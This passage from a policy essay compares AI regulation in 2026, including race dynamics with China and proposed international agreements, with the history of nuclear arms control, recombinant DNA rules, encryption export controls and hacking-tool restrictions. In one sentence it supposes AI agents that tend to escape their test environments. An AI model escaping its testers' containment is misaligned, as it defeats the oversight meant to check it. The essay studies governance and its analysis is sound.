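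The dispute is only weak evidence for the race models, because Britain is an ally, has no developer about to overtake OpenAI or Anthropic, and the official's stated concern was security. It is much stronger evidence that a government without frontier developers depends on the government that has them. It also illustrates a practical problem with national reviews, since only one country can go first. If three governments each needed two weeks and insisted on finishing before the next began, the reviews would take six weeks.

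### Whether regulation means losing to China

The strongest objection to national AI rules in the United States has been that they would let China win the AI race. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes the Trump administration's earlier approach as innovating rapidly without guardrails to beat China. By May 2026, the administration was expanding government testing of new models.

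Opponents of a pause in American AI development can point to how narrow the country's lead over China is. If China's best open model is 93 days behind on general capability, a three-month halt could erase that lead, and unreleased Chinese models may be closer. Opponents could make a stronger argument than their usual one by citing models of AI races, in which a leader that is comfortably ahead can be more cautious. A country that wants safe AI therefore has a reason to stay ahead, but only if it uses some of its lead to take more care.

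How much a rule reduces a developer's lead depends on what it delays. A 30-day review is about a third as long as a 93-day lead, but it delays only the release. The developer can keep training its next model during the review, so it loses little of its research lead, though it may lose some sales. A limit on training would reduce the lead much more, because it would slow the research itself. Both rules count as "regulation", but the argument about competition with China is far stronger against limits on training than against release reviews.

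The American lead over China in AI also depends on much more than regulation. The United States has far more AI computing capacity than China, and a 30-day review would do little to change that. The US official who accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's model also alleged that the company had used advanced Nvidia chips despite US export controls. If both allegations are true, protecting chips and models would do more to preserve the lead than exempting American companies from testing.

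China also regulates its AI developers, and since 2023 has required many public chatbots to pass a security assessment before launch. If the United States regulated its own developers, it would therefore not be competing against a country with no rules, though Chinese rules may cost developers less than American ones would and may address different dangers.

Rivals also share an interest in avoiding accidents. Hatz describes a study by Ding (2024) of US efforts to cooperate on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, some of which failed. Simple safety techniques were easier to share than complex ones, which required close technical work and a lot of trust because each side risked revealing sensitive information about its own weapons. AI developers would have the same difficulty. They could easily warn each other that a certain kind of agent tends to escape its test environment,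 but sharing a method for preventing it may reveal how they train their models.

Governments have also been badly wrong about a rival's lead. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, many American officials and politicians believed that it would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States. John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in the 1960 presidential election. In June 1961 US intelligence agencies still estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 launchers for intercontinental missiles. By September, with better satellite photographs, they had cut the estimate to between 10 and 25. The United States was in fact ahead, but fear of a Soviet lead had already helped to justify a large American build-up.

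Fear of China's progress in AI could be justified even though the earlier fear of the Soviet Union was mistaken. American officials had also underestimated the Soviet Union, which tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, years earlier than the CIA thought most likely. The lesson is to measure a rival's capabilities before giving up a safeguard. AI testers have an advantage over the analysts of 1961 because they can download and run China's open models, but they can't do this with models that Chinese companies keep private.

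Better photographs calmed American fears of a missile gap because they showed that the United States was well ahead. This need not contradict the claim that information makes races more dangerous, since in the race model a leader that knows it has a large lead can choose more safety. Photographs of a nearly equal Soviet force would have been much less reassuring.

### The agreements proposed in 2026

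As Washington restored AISI's access in October, Britain was preparing to call for international regulation of AI (Butcher, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, 2026). Three attempts at wider agreement followed in November. AI firms signed Macron's Paris Call, which a safety group criticised as weak (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, 2026). The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, demanded a global agreement on AI oversight within a year (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). The British Prime Minister's Office announced the proposed Manchester Compact (*We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

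| Initiative | Members | Duties | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Call, 9 November | Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents | No deadlines or common risk limits against which to check anyone |
| UN Secretary-General's call, 23 November | Addressed to all countries, with nothing yet to sign | Develop a global framework within a year | Independent oversight, in a form that countries would have to agree |
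| Manchester Compact, proposed 30 November | The G20, if Britain succeeds during its 2027 presidency | Human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and beneficial use | Independent checks, still to be negotiated |

The Paris Call is the only one of the three with signatories. Its shared alerts could be useful because a warning about an accident helps every developer and places little burden on the sender. But the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, so a signatory that delays a model for outside testing still has to worry about competitors that made no such promise. Because the commitment applies only "where appropriate", a signatory can also avoid the delay without breaking its promise.

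The Manchester Compact would have more suitable members, since the G20 includes both the United States and China, but their membership would also make strict duties harder to negotiate. Hatz cites Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), who argue that rivals won't consider a proposal fair if it locks in one country's advantage, which is how the Soviet Union saw the American Baruch Plan for controlling atomic energy in 1946. China would object to a compact that froze AI development at its present level for the same reason. Equal duties to report accidents would be easier for China to accept.

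Business Quarter reported in December that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wanted international principles to come before a dedicated British AI bill. Waiting protects British companies from costs their rivals don't bear, but it could also let one reluctant government delay Britain's own law. Britain could reduce that risk by first passing the measures that cost companies little, such as a duty to report serious incidents, which would hardly help a foreign competitor.

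Verification may be more feasible than the vague texts of 2026 suggest. Gan cites research arguing that inspectors can detect and count AI chips, and that monitoring them could show whether a developer was following rules on large training runs. Distinguishing safety research from work on stronger models is harder, because the same experiment can serve both. Chip inspections would also do little about an open-weight model after release, so an agreement would have to require testing before a developer publishes the parameters.

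## Nuclear technology, where governments led

The idea of enforcing an AI agreement by inspecting hardware draws heavily on nuclear arms control. Nuclear history also helps show how much it matters that private companies lead AI development. Governments funded and controlled nuclear technology in its early decades, as companies do with AI today, but those governments faced powerful rivals.

### From the first bomb to a treaty

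Scientists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. By the start of the Second World War, physicists in several countries knew that a bomb was possible in theory. The United States began the Manhattan Project, its secret bomb programme, in 1941.

| Date | Event | Time since the first test |
|---|---|---|
| July 1945 | The United States tests the first atomic bomb | |
| June 1946 | The United States presents the Baruch Plan for international control | 11 months |
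| August 1946 | The US Atomic Energy Act becomes law | 1 year |
| August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first bomb | 4 years |
| 1957 | Governments found the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | 12 years |
| July 1968 | Countries begin signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | 23 years |
| March 1970 | The NPT takes effect | Over 24½ years |

Congress took about a year to pass a law giving the government a near-monopoly on atomic energy, while an international treaty took almost 25 years to come into force. Both periods began with the same bomb, so the speed of the technology can't explain the difference. The treaty took longer because rival countries had to agree on it.

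The technology changed greatly in the meantime. The world had about 170 nuclear weapons in 1949 and more than 10,000 by 1959, so the number doubled about every 20 months. Britain, France and China also tested bombs before 1968. Even so, the treaty's central rule didn't go out of date, because it forbids most members to acquire any nuclear explosives, and a hydrogen bomb needs much the same materials as the bombs of 1945.

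### What the US government knew

American officials could easily find out what their own bombs could do because government laboratories had designed them. They knew much less about the Soviet programme. In September 1944, the senior science officials Vannevar Bush and James Conant advised that other countries could catch up within four years. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how longer estimates prevailed. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union had only poor uranium and would need a "revolution in extraction techniques" to use it quickly. The first Soviet test came four years and one month after the first American one.

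State ownership didn't keep the knowledge secret either. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the project's British team, passed information to the Soviet Union. In August 1945, the US government also published an official account of the bomb's development, with Groves's support, and the Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies of a translation. Groves had removed a reference to an unexpected reactor problem from the second edition, but Soviet officials compared the two editions and noticed the omission.

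Expert advice could also be wrong, or fail to reach the people who made policy. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and other consultants wrote the most detailed American proposal for international control, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946. Their plan relied partly on "denaturing" reactor fuel, or adding another isotope to make it hard to use in a bomb. Other scientists soon objected, correctly, that this was impractical. President Truman then chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to negotiate at the United Nations, and Baruch picked advisers who knew little about atomic energy.

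### Why the Baruch Plan failed

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run all the activities that could lead to a bomb. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that no single country would hold them all if the arrangement collapsed. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) notes that the report's consultants also wanted the authority to do leading research, because they thought an agency that only enforced rules would not know enough to recognise a new threat.

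Baruch kept much of this proposal but added penalties that no member of the UN Security Council could veto. His plan would have started with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States kept its bombs until the end. Five days after Baruch presented it, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed that countries ban nuclear weapons first and consider how to check compliance only afterwards, according to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*.

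The order mattered because whichever side acted first would be vulnerable. If the Soviet Union revealed its mines and laboratories and the United States then withdrew, the Americans would have both their bombs and a list of targets. If the United States destroyed its bombs within three months, as Gromyko proposed, the Soviet Union could secretly build one and have a monopoly. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, compared the Soviet position to a hand of two cards: American ignorance of Soviet research and of Soviet uranium supplies. Baruch was asking the Soviet Union to give up both before the United States decided whether to go ahead with the deal.

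Stricter inspection would not have solved the problem, because any inspection thorough enough to rule out a secret Soviet bomb would also have shown American planners where to strike.

On 31 December 1946, ten members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted for the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was in effect a veto.

The evidence in Zaidi and Dafoe makes it unlikely that Baruch's harsher terms ruined a real chance of agreement. Stalin was fully committed to building a bomb after August 1945 and opposed foreign inspections, and Gromyko said four decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Many American officials also wanted to keep the bomb, because they expected a long monopoly and thought they needed it to defend Europe. Summerscales writes that the Soviets were cautiously interested in the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which suggests that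 milder terms might have had a chance. Zaidi and Dafoe nonetheless conclude that better policymaking would probably not have saved the plan.

### What had changed by 1968

By 1968 the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other. Hatz cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who argue that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both saw an advantage in stopping more countries from getting the bomb.

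The treaty also demanded far less of the superpowers than Baruch's plan had. The five countries that had already tested a bomb kept their weapons and promised to negotiate on disarmament. The other members gave up the right to build nuclear weapons and accepted inspections in return for access to civilian nuclear technology.

The NPT therefore avoided the problem that had defeated the Baruch Plan, because it brought inspectors into countries such as West Germany and Japan without requiring the Soviet Union to open its weapons plants. American and Soviet inspectors began visiting each other's missile bases only in 1988, under a separate treaty, almost 43 years after the first bomb. Before then, each side mostly watched the other from a distance with satellites, seismic sensors and air samples. The 43-year delay is the more worrying precedent for AI because the United States and China would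 have to check each other.

### What inspectors could measure

A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and making either usually takes large, expensive plants. IAEA inspectors measure the material at these plants and compare the results with the operators' records. Los Alamos, the government laboratory that designed the first bombs, developed many of the instruments the inspectors use. It set up a safeguards programme in the mid-1960s and still trains every IAEA inspector. State ownership helped because the people who knew most about bomb material already worked for a government.

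Inspectors also know how much missing material should worry them. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. But if a plant handles eight tonnes of plutonium a year, up to 80 kilograms could be unaccounted for, enough for ten bombs, even if inspectors can measure the plutonium to within 1%.

Finding a secret nuclear plant is harder than inspecting a known one. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's hidden nuclear programme in 2002. IAEA inspectors then found that Iran had broken its obligations. The agency can't punish violators itself, so it reported Iran to the UN Security Council, which imposed sanctions.

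This record is still much better than that of the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal inspections. The Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons while it was a member, and the world learned of this from defectors.

### The agency that promoted what it regulated

In the United States, government expertise did not guarantee good regulation. The 1946 Act created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to run the country's nuclear programme. In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies, mostly because officials feared losing the country's lead and prestige to Britain or the Soviet Union. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) quotes a commissioner who warned in 1953 of a "nuclear power race". The 1954 law gave the AEC three jobs: making weapons, promoting nuclear power and protecting the public from its dangers.

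The AEC had run experimental reactors for years but still could not answer some basic safety questions, such as how radiation affects the materials inside a reactor. It judged each application separately and could let a company start building before all the safety questions were settled. This was sensible for a new technology, but it left much to the judgment of officials who wanted the plants built. One commissioner, Willard Libby, feared in 1955 that "unnecessary regulation" would kill the industry before it got started.

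In January 1956 a group of utilities applied to build a fast breeder reactor, which produces more nuclear fuel than it uses, on Lake Erie near Detroit. The Atomic Energy Commission's outside safety advisers had reservations, but the commission granted a construction permit. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in October 1966, though without a dangerous release of radiation.

A state monopoly on expertise can also give a few officials too much influence. Physics Today's *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design* blames Milton Shaw, who directed the AEC's reactor development, for narrowing the civilian programme to a single goal, the liquid-metal breeder. The author, a former Los Alamos employee, argues that Shaw's mistakes had long-term consequences for safety. This is one person's reading, but it illustrates why Collingridge advised keeping several technical options open.

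During the 1960s, more and more critics called the AEC's safety rules too weak. By 1974, both supporters and opponents of nuclear power wanted separate agencies for promotion and regulation, according to *Our History* by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Congress abolished the AEC that year. Its two successors, the NRC for regulation and another agency for energy research, began work on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The new regulator did not guarantee safety either. Four years later, about half of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

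Congress took 20 years to separate the Atomic Energy Commission's two jobs, promoting nuclear power and regulating it, although the conflict between them was visible by 1956. CAISI, the US body that tests AI models, belongs to the Commerce Department, which also promotes American business. CAISI doesn't license models, so its conflict of interest is weaker than the AEC's was. If Congress gave CAISI licensing power, it would have good reason to move CAISI to an independent agency first.

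### Which nuclear lessons apply to AI

Critics of the nuclear analogy correctly object that AI is software with uses throughout the economy, companies develop it, it changes faster than nuclear technology, and people disagree about its dangers. But Hatz found that many of the 43 works she reviewed don't depend on a close resemblance between the two. Some borrow concepts such as deterrence, others identify mistakes to avoid, and some use the proposals of 1946 to show that governments can seriously consider radical ideas after a shock.

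The problem of who moves first also applies to AI. If China had to reveal its data centres before the United States accepted any limit, it would have the same objection as the Soviet Union. A fair agreement would need simultaneous steps, each small enough that neither country would lose much if the other cheated.

Secrecy failed for nuclear technology and would fail for AI too. Hatz describes a study by Ord (2022), who argues that key ideas about AI would leak even from a project as well guarded as Los Alamos. Rivals would then stay close behind, so a developer shouldn't postpone safety research in the hope that it will have plenty of time after building a very powerful system. The argument is even stronger for companies, because their employees can leave for a competitor.

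The conditions that made the NPT possible are harder to reproduce for AI. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that additional nuclear weapons are worth much less once a country can reliably strike back after an attack. It can then stop building without becoming much less safe. AI has no obvious point at which more capability stops being useful, so a country that accepts a limit may be giving up much more.

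Hendrycks and colleagues (2025, also in Hatz's review) suggest that rivals could instead deter each other by threatening to sabotage any attempt to dominate through superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". It would work only if each country could recognise such an attempt in time and stop it. Seismometers can detect a nuclear test from thousands of kilometres away, but a training run gives no comparable signal, and acting on a mistaken guess could start a war.

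Hatz also finds that most studies of an "IAEA for AI" stress its limits, including the nuclear agency's weak enforcement and the difficulty of monitoring software. Researchers who study domestic safety rules are more optimistic. One proposal, taken from nuclear regulation, would require AI developers to show that certain risks are below a fixed limit. The principle is sound, but developers would struggle to meet the requirement for now because current tests are much better at showing that a model has a dangerous ability than that it lacks one.

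### Chips as the counterpart to fissile material

Advanced chips are the most commonly proposed AI equivalent of plutonium and enriched uranium. Developers need large numbers of them to train a frontier model, few companies can make them, and inspectors can count them. Sastry and colleagues (2024) argue that governments can control hardware in ways they can't control data or algorithms.

O'Keefe (2024) builds on this with a proposal called "Chips for Peace". Participating countries would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits and restrict supplies to countries that did not join. The name comes from "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civilian nuclear technology. That programme is a mixed precedent, because some countries that received civilian nuclear help, such as India, later built bombs. Excluded countries could also complain, as many have about the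 nuclear regime, that a small club was protecting its advantage.

Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that chips differ from uranium in two important ways. Chips aren't radioactive, so hidden ones are harder to detect. They also produce trained models, which have no nuclear equivalent because anyone who copies one gets the finished product without needing the chips that trained it.

Another problem is that better methods keep reducing the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability, whereas a bomb needs about as much plutonium today as it did decades ago. If the computation needed halved every year, a developer that needed 10,000 chips today would need only 1,250 in three years, and inspectors would have to look for ever smaller sites.

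Inspectors at AI data centres would also see more than their hosts wanted to show. A large data centre may serve banks, hospitals and the military at once, whereas an inspector at a uranium enrichment plant learns little about the rest of the economy or the armed forces. A government therefore has more reason to keep a rival's inspectors out of its data centres.

The scarcity of a key input may not last either. In 1946, planners wanted to control uranium mines because they thought good ore was rare. By the 1950s prospectors had found much more of it, so control through ownership of the mines was no longer workable. Inspectors could still concentrate on the few plants that enriched uranium or separated plutonium. If AI chips became common, governments would similarly have to concentrate on the factories and specialised machines that make them.

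According to Hatz, Baker (2023) thinks governments could reduce these problems to a level that nuclear inspectors have successfully handled, provided they focus on chips and develop the methods in advance. The nuclear record suggests that methods can be developed in advance. Los Alamos was working on safeguards several years before the NPT took effect, and could start that work without any country agreeing to the treaty.

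## Gene splicing, encryption and hacking tools, where others led

Governments built the first atomic bombs and could control the materials and most of the experts. But universities, companies and hobbyists did much of the leading work on gene splicing, modern encryption and hacking tools, so officials had to write rules for technologies that other people already had. The US government had rules for gene splicing within three years. It tried to restrict encryption for more than two decades, then gave up most of its controls. A control on hacking tools took over eight years to reach American law, and the final version was much weaker than the first draft.

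### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA combines genetic material from different sources. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) recounts that the biologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg to object. Pollack later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition". Berg consulted colleagues and postponed the experiment.

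The technique soon became much easier. In 1972 a California laboratory isolated an enzyme that cuts DNA and leaves "sticky" ends, which join to any DNA cut the same way. At a conference in June 1973, Herbert Boyer reported that his team had used the enzyme to combine genes for resistance to two antibiotics. Someone called out, "Now we can combine any DNA." The participants asked the US National Academy of Sciences to study the danger, and the academy put Berg in charge.

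In July 1974 Berg's committee asked scientists everywhere to stop two kinds of experiment. One kind could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other linked DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that could copy itself in a new host. The committee also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to write guidelines.

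About 150 scientists from 13 countries met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, in February 1975 to decide how to resume gene-splicing experiments. They agreed to match precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment. These included physical precautions, such as sealed laboratories, and biological ones, such as using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. On the last evening, lawyers described how courts and labour regulators might step in, which made the scientists more determined to finish their own rules. Only four or five people voted against the final statement. The next day, an NIH committee adopted it as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. The full NIH guidelines followed on 23 June 1976.

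The rules came quickly mainly because the NIH director could already set conditions for the agency's grants and didn't need a new law. The scientists had also reported the danger themselves and drafted most of the precautions, so officials didn't have to discover it or negotiate access to the research. A pause that applied to every laboratory was also easier for each scientist to accept, because rivals could not use it to get ahead.

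NIH saved more time by taking a legal risk. Federal law required an environmental impact statement for actions that would significantly affect the environment, and preparing one could take years. Donald Fredrickson, the NIH director at the time, explains in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that scientists were becoming less willing to follow the voluntary agreement, so he released the guidelines without waiting for the statement, which NIH finished 16 months later. Opponents sued, but in March 1978 a court found that the agency had examined the consequences closely enough.

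NIH issued the guidelines in 1976 and made following them a condition of its funding. Other federal agencies adopted them for the research they supported, but the guidelines didn't bind companies spending their own money. Genentech, one of the first gene-splicing companies, opened that same year. A committee of federal agencies concluded that covering everyone would require a new law. Members of Congress introduced 12 bills in 1977 and 1978, but scientists lobbied against them and none passed.

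On the day NIH published its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, debated a total ban that would have covered Harvard and MIT, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015). In 1977 the city instead made the guidelines binding on everyone within its borders, which Congress did not do nationally. The federal government later asked regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration to use their existing powers over companies. NIH was badly placed to supervise companies because it had limited ability to protect the trade secrets they would have to submit.

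NIH found the guidelines harder to change than to write. According to Fredrickson, they clearly needed revision within six months, partly because the drafters had not consulted enough experts on infection, who knew that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was unlikely to cause an epidemic. But NIH had included no procedure for revising the rules, and critics now demanded hearings and reviews at every step. The revised version took effect in January 1979, two years after the committee began work on it. It exempted many experiments and included a procedure for further changes.

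A pause followed by rules that NIH gradually relaxed was a reasonable response to this version of the evidence dilemma. Nobody in 1974 could show that the experiments were harmless, and some of the forbidden experiments could have settled the question. The feared dangers never appeared, so the precautions can look unnecessary in hindsight, and they did have drawbacks. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes a 1973 meeting on virus research at which Francis Black of Yale warned that safety measures would reduce the number of grants and delay progress against cancer. A faster way to relax the rules would have improved the response.

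Funding conditions also could not bind a hostile government. A Soviet delegate told the Asilomar meeting that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community. The Biological Weapons Convention took effect the following month. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) contrasts the convention with Asilomar because states organised it. The convention did not stop the Soviet Union's secret weapons programme either.

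### Encryption

For decades after the Second World War, governments bought nearly all high-grade encryption equipment. That began to change in 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first agreeing on a secret key. Shoppers rely on it to send card numbers safely to unfamiliar websites. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, had worked out the main ideas a few years earlier but kept them secret until 1997, so Britain's early lead gave it no control over how the technology developed after 1976.

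The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, wanted the same kind of legal control over cryptographic research that existed over atomic energy. A committee set up to study the question proposed only that authors voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publication. Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, call the NSA's effort a dramatic failure.

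Officials had more success with products. US law classed encryption as a munition, so a company needed a separate licence for each foreign customer. Approval could take weeks or months, and companies that sold through dealers often didn't know who the final customer was. Most large American computer companies made more than half their sales abroad. Making a strong version for Americans and a weak one for everybody else was expensive, so many companies sold only the weak one. The export rules therefore weakened security inside the United States too, even though Congress had never restricted encryption there.

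In 1992 the government agreed to approve certain products quickly if their encryption keys had no more than 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. At the time, a personal computer could break a 40-bit key in about a month. If computers doubled in speed every 18 months, the same attack would take about 18 hours by 2000. Like a compute threshold for AI, the 40-bit limit was a fixed number whose meaning changed as the technology improved.

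Free software was a bigger problem for the government. In 1991 the American programmer Philip Zimmermann released PGP, a program for encrypting email with much longer keys than the export rules allowed, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal investigators investigated him for about three years before dropping the case in 1996. During that time MIT Press published the program's source code as a book, in a typeface that a scanner could easily read. The government did not try to stop it, probably because the US Constitution gives books strong protection. In another case, the State Department allowed the export of a cryptography textbook but not of a disk containing the code printed in it.

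In 1993 the government also announced an alternative, the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls with an 80-bit key. The standard method at the time used 56 bits, so an attacker would have had about 17 million times as many keys to try with Clipper. But government agencies would hold a copy of each chip's key, so that police with legal authority could listen. Few people wanted to buy the chip. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way to use its encryption while blocking the government's access.

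*A Milestone in Encryption Control*, a study of why the policy failed, lists conflict with Congress and companies' fear of losing foreign sales among the proposed causes. It finds that earlier research did little to establish how much each cause mattered. The fear of losing sales was reasonable, since a foreign bank had an obvious reason to avoid a product whose keys the US government kept.

The courts added to the pressure but did not settle whether the export rules were constitutional. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, sued in 1995 for the right to publish an encryption program. In 1999 three appeals judges ruled that the export rules unconstitutionally restrained speech. The full court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but the government changed the rules first. Another appeals court ruled in April 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code as speech.

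By then foreign competitors were selling the same thing. An industry-sponsored study in 1999 counted 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries. According to the law firm Reed Smith (2000), American companies complained that the rules stopped them from exporting even fairly weak encryption that customers could easily buy elsewhere. This argument was much stronger in 1999 than it would have been in 1977, when few companies anywhere sold such products.

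On 12 January 2000 the Commerce Department announced rules that let companies export encryption of any strength to most private buyers. Police and intelligence officials had warned that widespread strong encryption would cripple their ability to track criminals and terrorists, as Schwartz (2000) reported in *U.S. Eases Encryption Export Rules*.

When the U.S. government relaxed its encryption export rules, it gave up most of its power to block products but kept some restrictions and could still learn what companies were selling. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Announces Streamlined Encryption Export Regulations* (2000), most products still needed a one-time technical review, and companies had to report some exports afterwards. Sales of specialised products to foreign governments still required a licence, and exports to seven countries, including Iran and North Korea,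 remained restricted. Programmers who published their source code only had to send the department a copy of the code or its internet address.

Once encryption methods were published, the government could no longer contain them, but PGP was awkward to use and most people never installed it. Export rules still kept strong encryption out of many ordinary products until competition from foreign suppliers made the rules too costly for American companies. Diffie and Landau call export control "remarkably effective" at reducing the use of cryptography at home and abroad. It also left people's messages and records with weaker protection.

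The NSA had some of the world's best cryptographers and understood very well what strong encryption would do to its work. The government's main problem was that it lacked power over the people who wrote encryption software.

### Hacking tools

As encryption spread, intercepted messages became harder to read, and some governments broke into people's phones and computers instead, using spyware bought from companies. By 2011, journalists and activists had found that some governments were using such spyware against dissidents.

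In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to restrict exports of these tools. The arrangement is a group of countries (41 at the time, including the United States, Russia and most of Europe) that keeps common lists of weapons and dual-use goods. It has no power of its own, so each member writes the restrictions into its own law.

The new entry defined "intrusion software" as software that somebody had built or adapted specifically to escape the notice of monitoring tools or to get past a device's defences. The software also had to extract or change data, or alter a program's normal path so that the program would run instructions from outside. The drafters knew that security researchers exchange samples of malicious code, so they restricted the products used to create, deliver or control intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself.

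Defenders use most of the same techniques. Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014), in a paper criticising the definition, gave the example of Detours, a Microsoft library that intercepts a program's instructions and redirects them. Programmers use it to repair security flaws in running software. BlackICE, the first personal firewall for Windows, installed itself by changing the operating system's normal path. Researchers also write exploits to prove that a flaw is real. Sergey Bratus, a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, told Engadget (*Weaponizing code*, 2015) that he could not claim a flaw existed without a working exploit, just as a physicist could not claim a phenomenon without an experiment.

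People involved in the negotiations told Just Security that they had meant to curb the trade in systems for running intrusion software, such as commercial surveillance programs, not the trade in exploits that researchers use. But exporters have to follow the text of a rule, and a company that guesses wrongly about its purpose can face prosecution.

In May 2015 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published its draft, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, which proposed requiring a licence to export the items it covered to any country except Canada. The draft expressly included products for penetration testing, in which a security firm attacks a client's network with permission to find its weaknesses. It also covered unpublished research on how to exploit flaws. Officials would normally refuse a licence for tools that could exploit flaws unknown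 to the software's maker, though those are the flaws defenders most need to learn about.

The department received almost 300 comments. Google expected to need thousands of licences, perhaps tens of thousands. Martin and Willis (2015), two of its employees, wrote that the rule could cover emails, bug reports and even some in-person conversations. They asked for a permanent exemption for anyone who reports a flaw to the company that can fix it. Without one, a flaw might stay open to attackers while a researcher waited for permission to report it. The Register (2015) reported the objection that independent researchers, unlike a defence company such as Boeing, could not afford specialist export lawyers.

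Some supporters of the control agreed that the draft went too far. Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* supported restrictions on spyware but found that the American text lacked strong, clear protection for research. Bratus and his colleagues proposed a definition based on secretly sending data out of a computer without permission, since spyware has to do this to be useful. This definition would have fit surveillance better but would have missed tools that destroy data instead of stealing it.

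The United States withdrew from its own draft and asked the other members to change the entry. They agreed in December 2017 to three main changes:

- The entry now referred to "command and control", which describes the tools an attacker uses to run an operation more precisely.
- People could share technology to disclose a flaw or respond to an attack.
- Products that only deliver ordinary software updates no longer counted.

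The Commerce Department published an interim rule on exports of hacking tools in October 2021. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021), companies could send the tools to most countries without a licence, but faced restrictions on sales to certain governments and some private buyers. They could not use this exemption if they knew, or had reason to know, that somebody would use the tools on a computer without its owner's permission. The rule took effect in March 2022, and officials made final corrections that May.

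This last condition is the most important improvement. A penetration tester and a criminal may run the same program, and the difference is whether the system's owner agreed to it, which no description of the code's function can capture. *The Wassenaar Arrangement's intent fallacy* (Bratus, 2015) had criticised the original definition for trying to avoid questions of intent. The drawback of considering intent is that exporters have to investigate their customers. The Federal Register (2022) records a complaint that researchers would have to check whether a foreign colleague worked for a government. Officials kept the requirement because a restricted government could otherwise obtain the tools through an individual.

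The United States normally adopts Wassenaar changes within a few months, according to Steptoe's *Cybersecurity Community Beware*. This one took more than eight years. The delay wasn't inevitable, since the European Union had adopted the original entry by the end of 2014, but members later had to correct the version Europe adopted. The American delay came partly from finding out what the definition would do before enforcing it.

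The control didn't end the spyware trade either. In November 2021, two weeks after publishing the interim rule, the Commerce Department restricted American exports to NSO Group, an Israeli company whose spyware governments had used against journalists and activists. Restricting a named company is cruder than controlling a defined technology, but it doesn't accidentally restrict defenders. Better definitions are also hard to agree on because Wassenaar members decide by consensus. Wasil and colleagues report accusations that Russia has blocked updates to the lists.

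Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019) find parallels between the intrusion-software dispute and earlier export controls, and stress how hard it is to define a cyber weapon rigorously. AI models make the definition even harder. Claude Mythos Preview, unlike penetration-testing software, was not designed for hacking.

### Comparing the four technologies

The table adds nuclear technology to the three cases. It counts time from the event named in each cell, because the technologies have no common starting point.

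| | Nuclear weapons | Recombinant DNA | Encryption | Hacking tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of change | Arsenals grew quickly, but the essential materials stayed the same | Fast in the first few years | Fast growth in computing power, slower change in the basic methods | Constant, as people keep finding new flaws |
| Who led | Governments | University scientists with public money | Governments at first, then academics, companies and volunteers | Companies, independent researchers, criminals and intelligence agencies |
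| Rivals | Two superpowers, then a few more states | Many laboratories, mostly in friendly countries | Hundreds of products from at least 35 countries | Too many to count |
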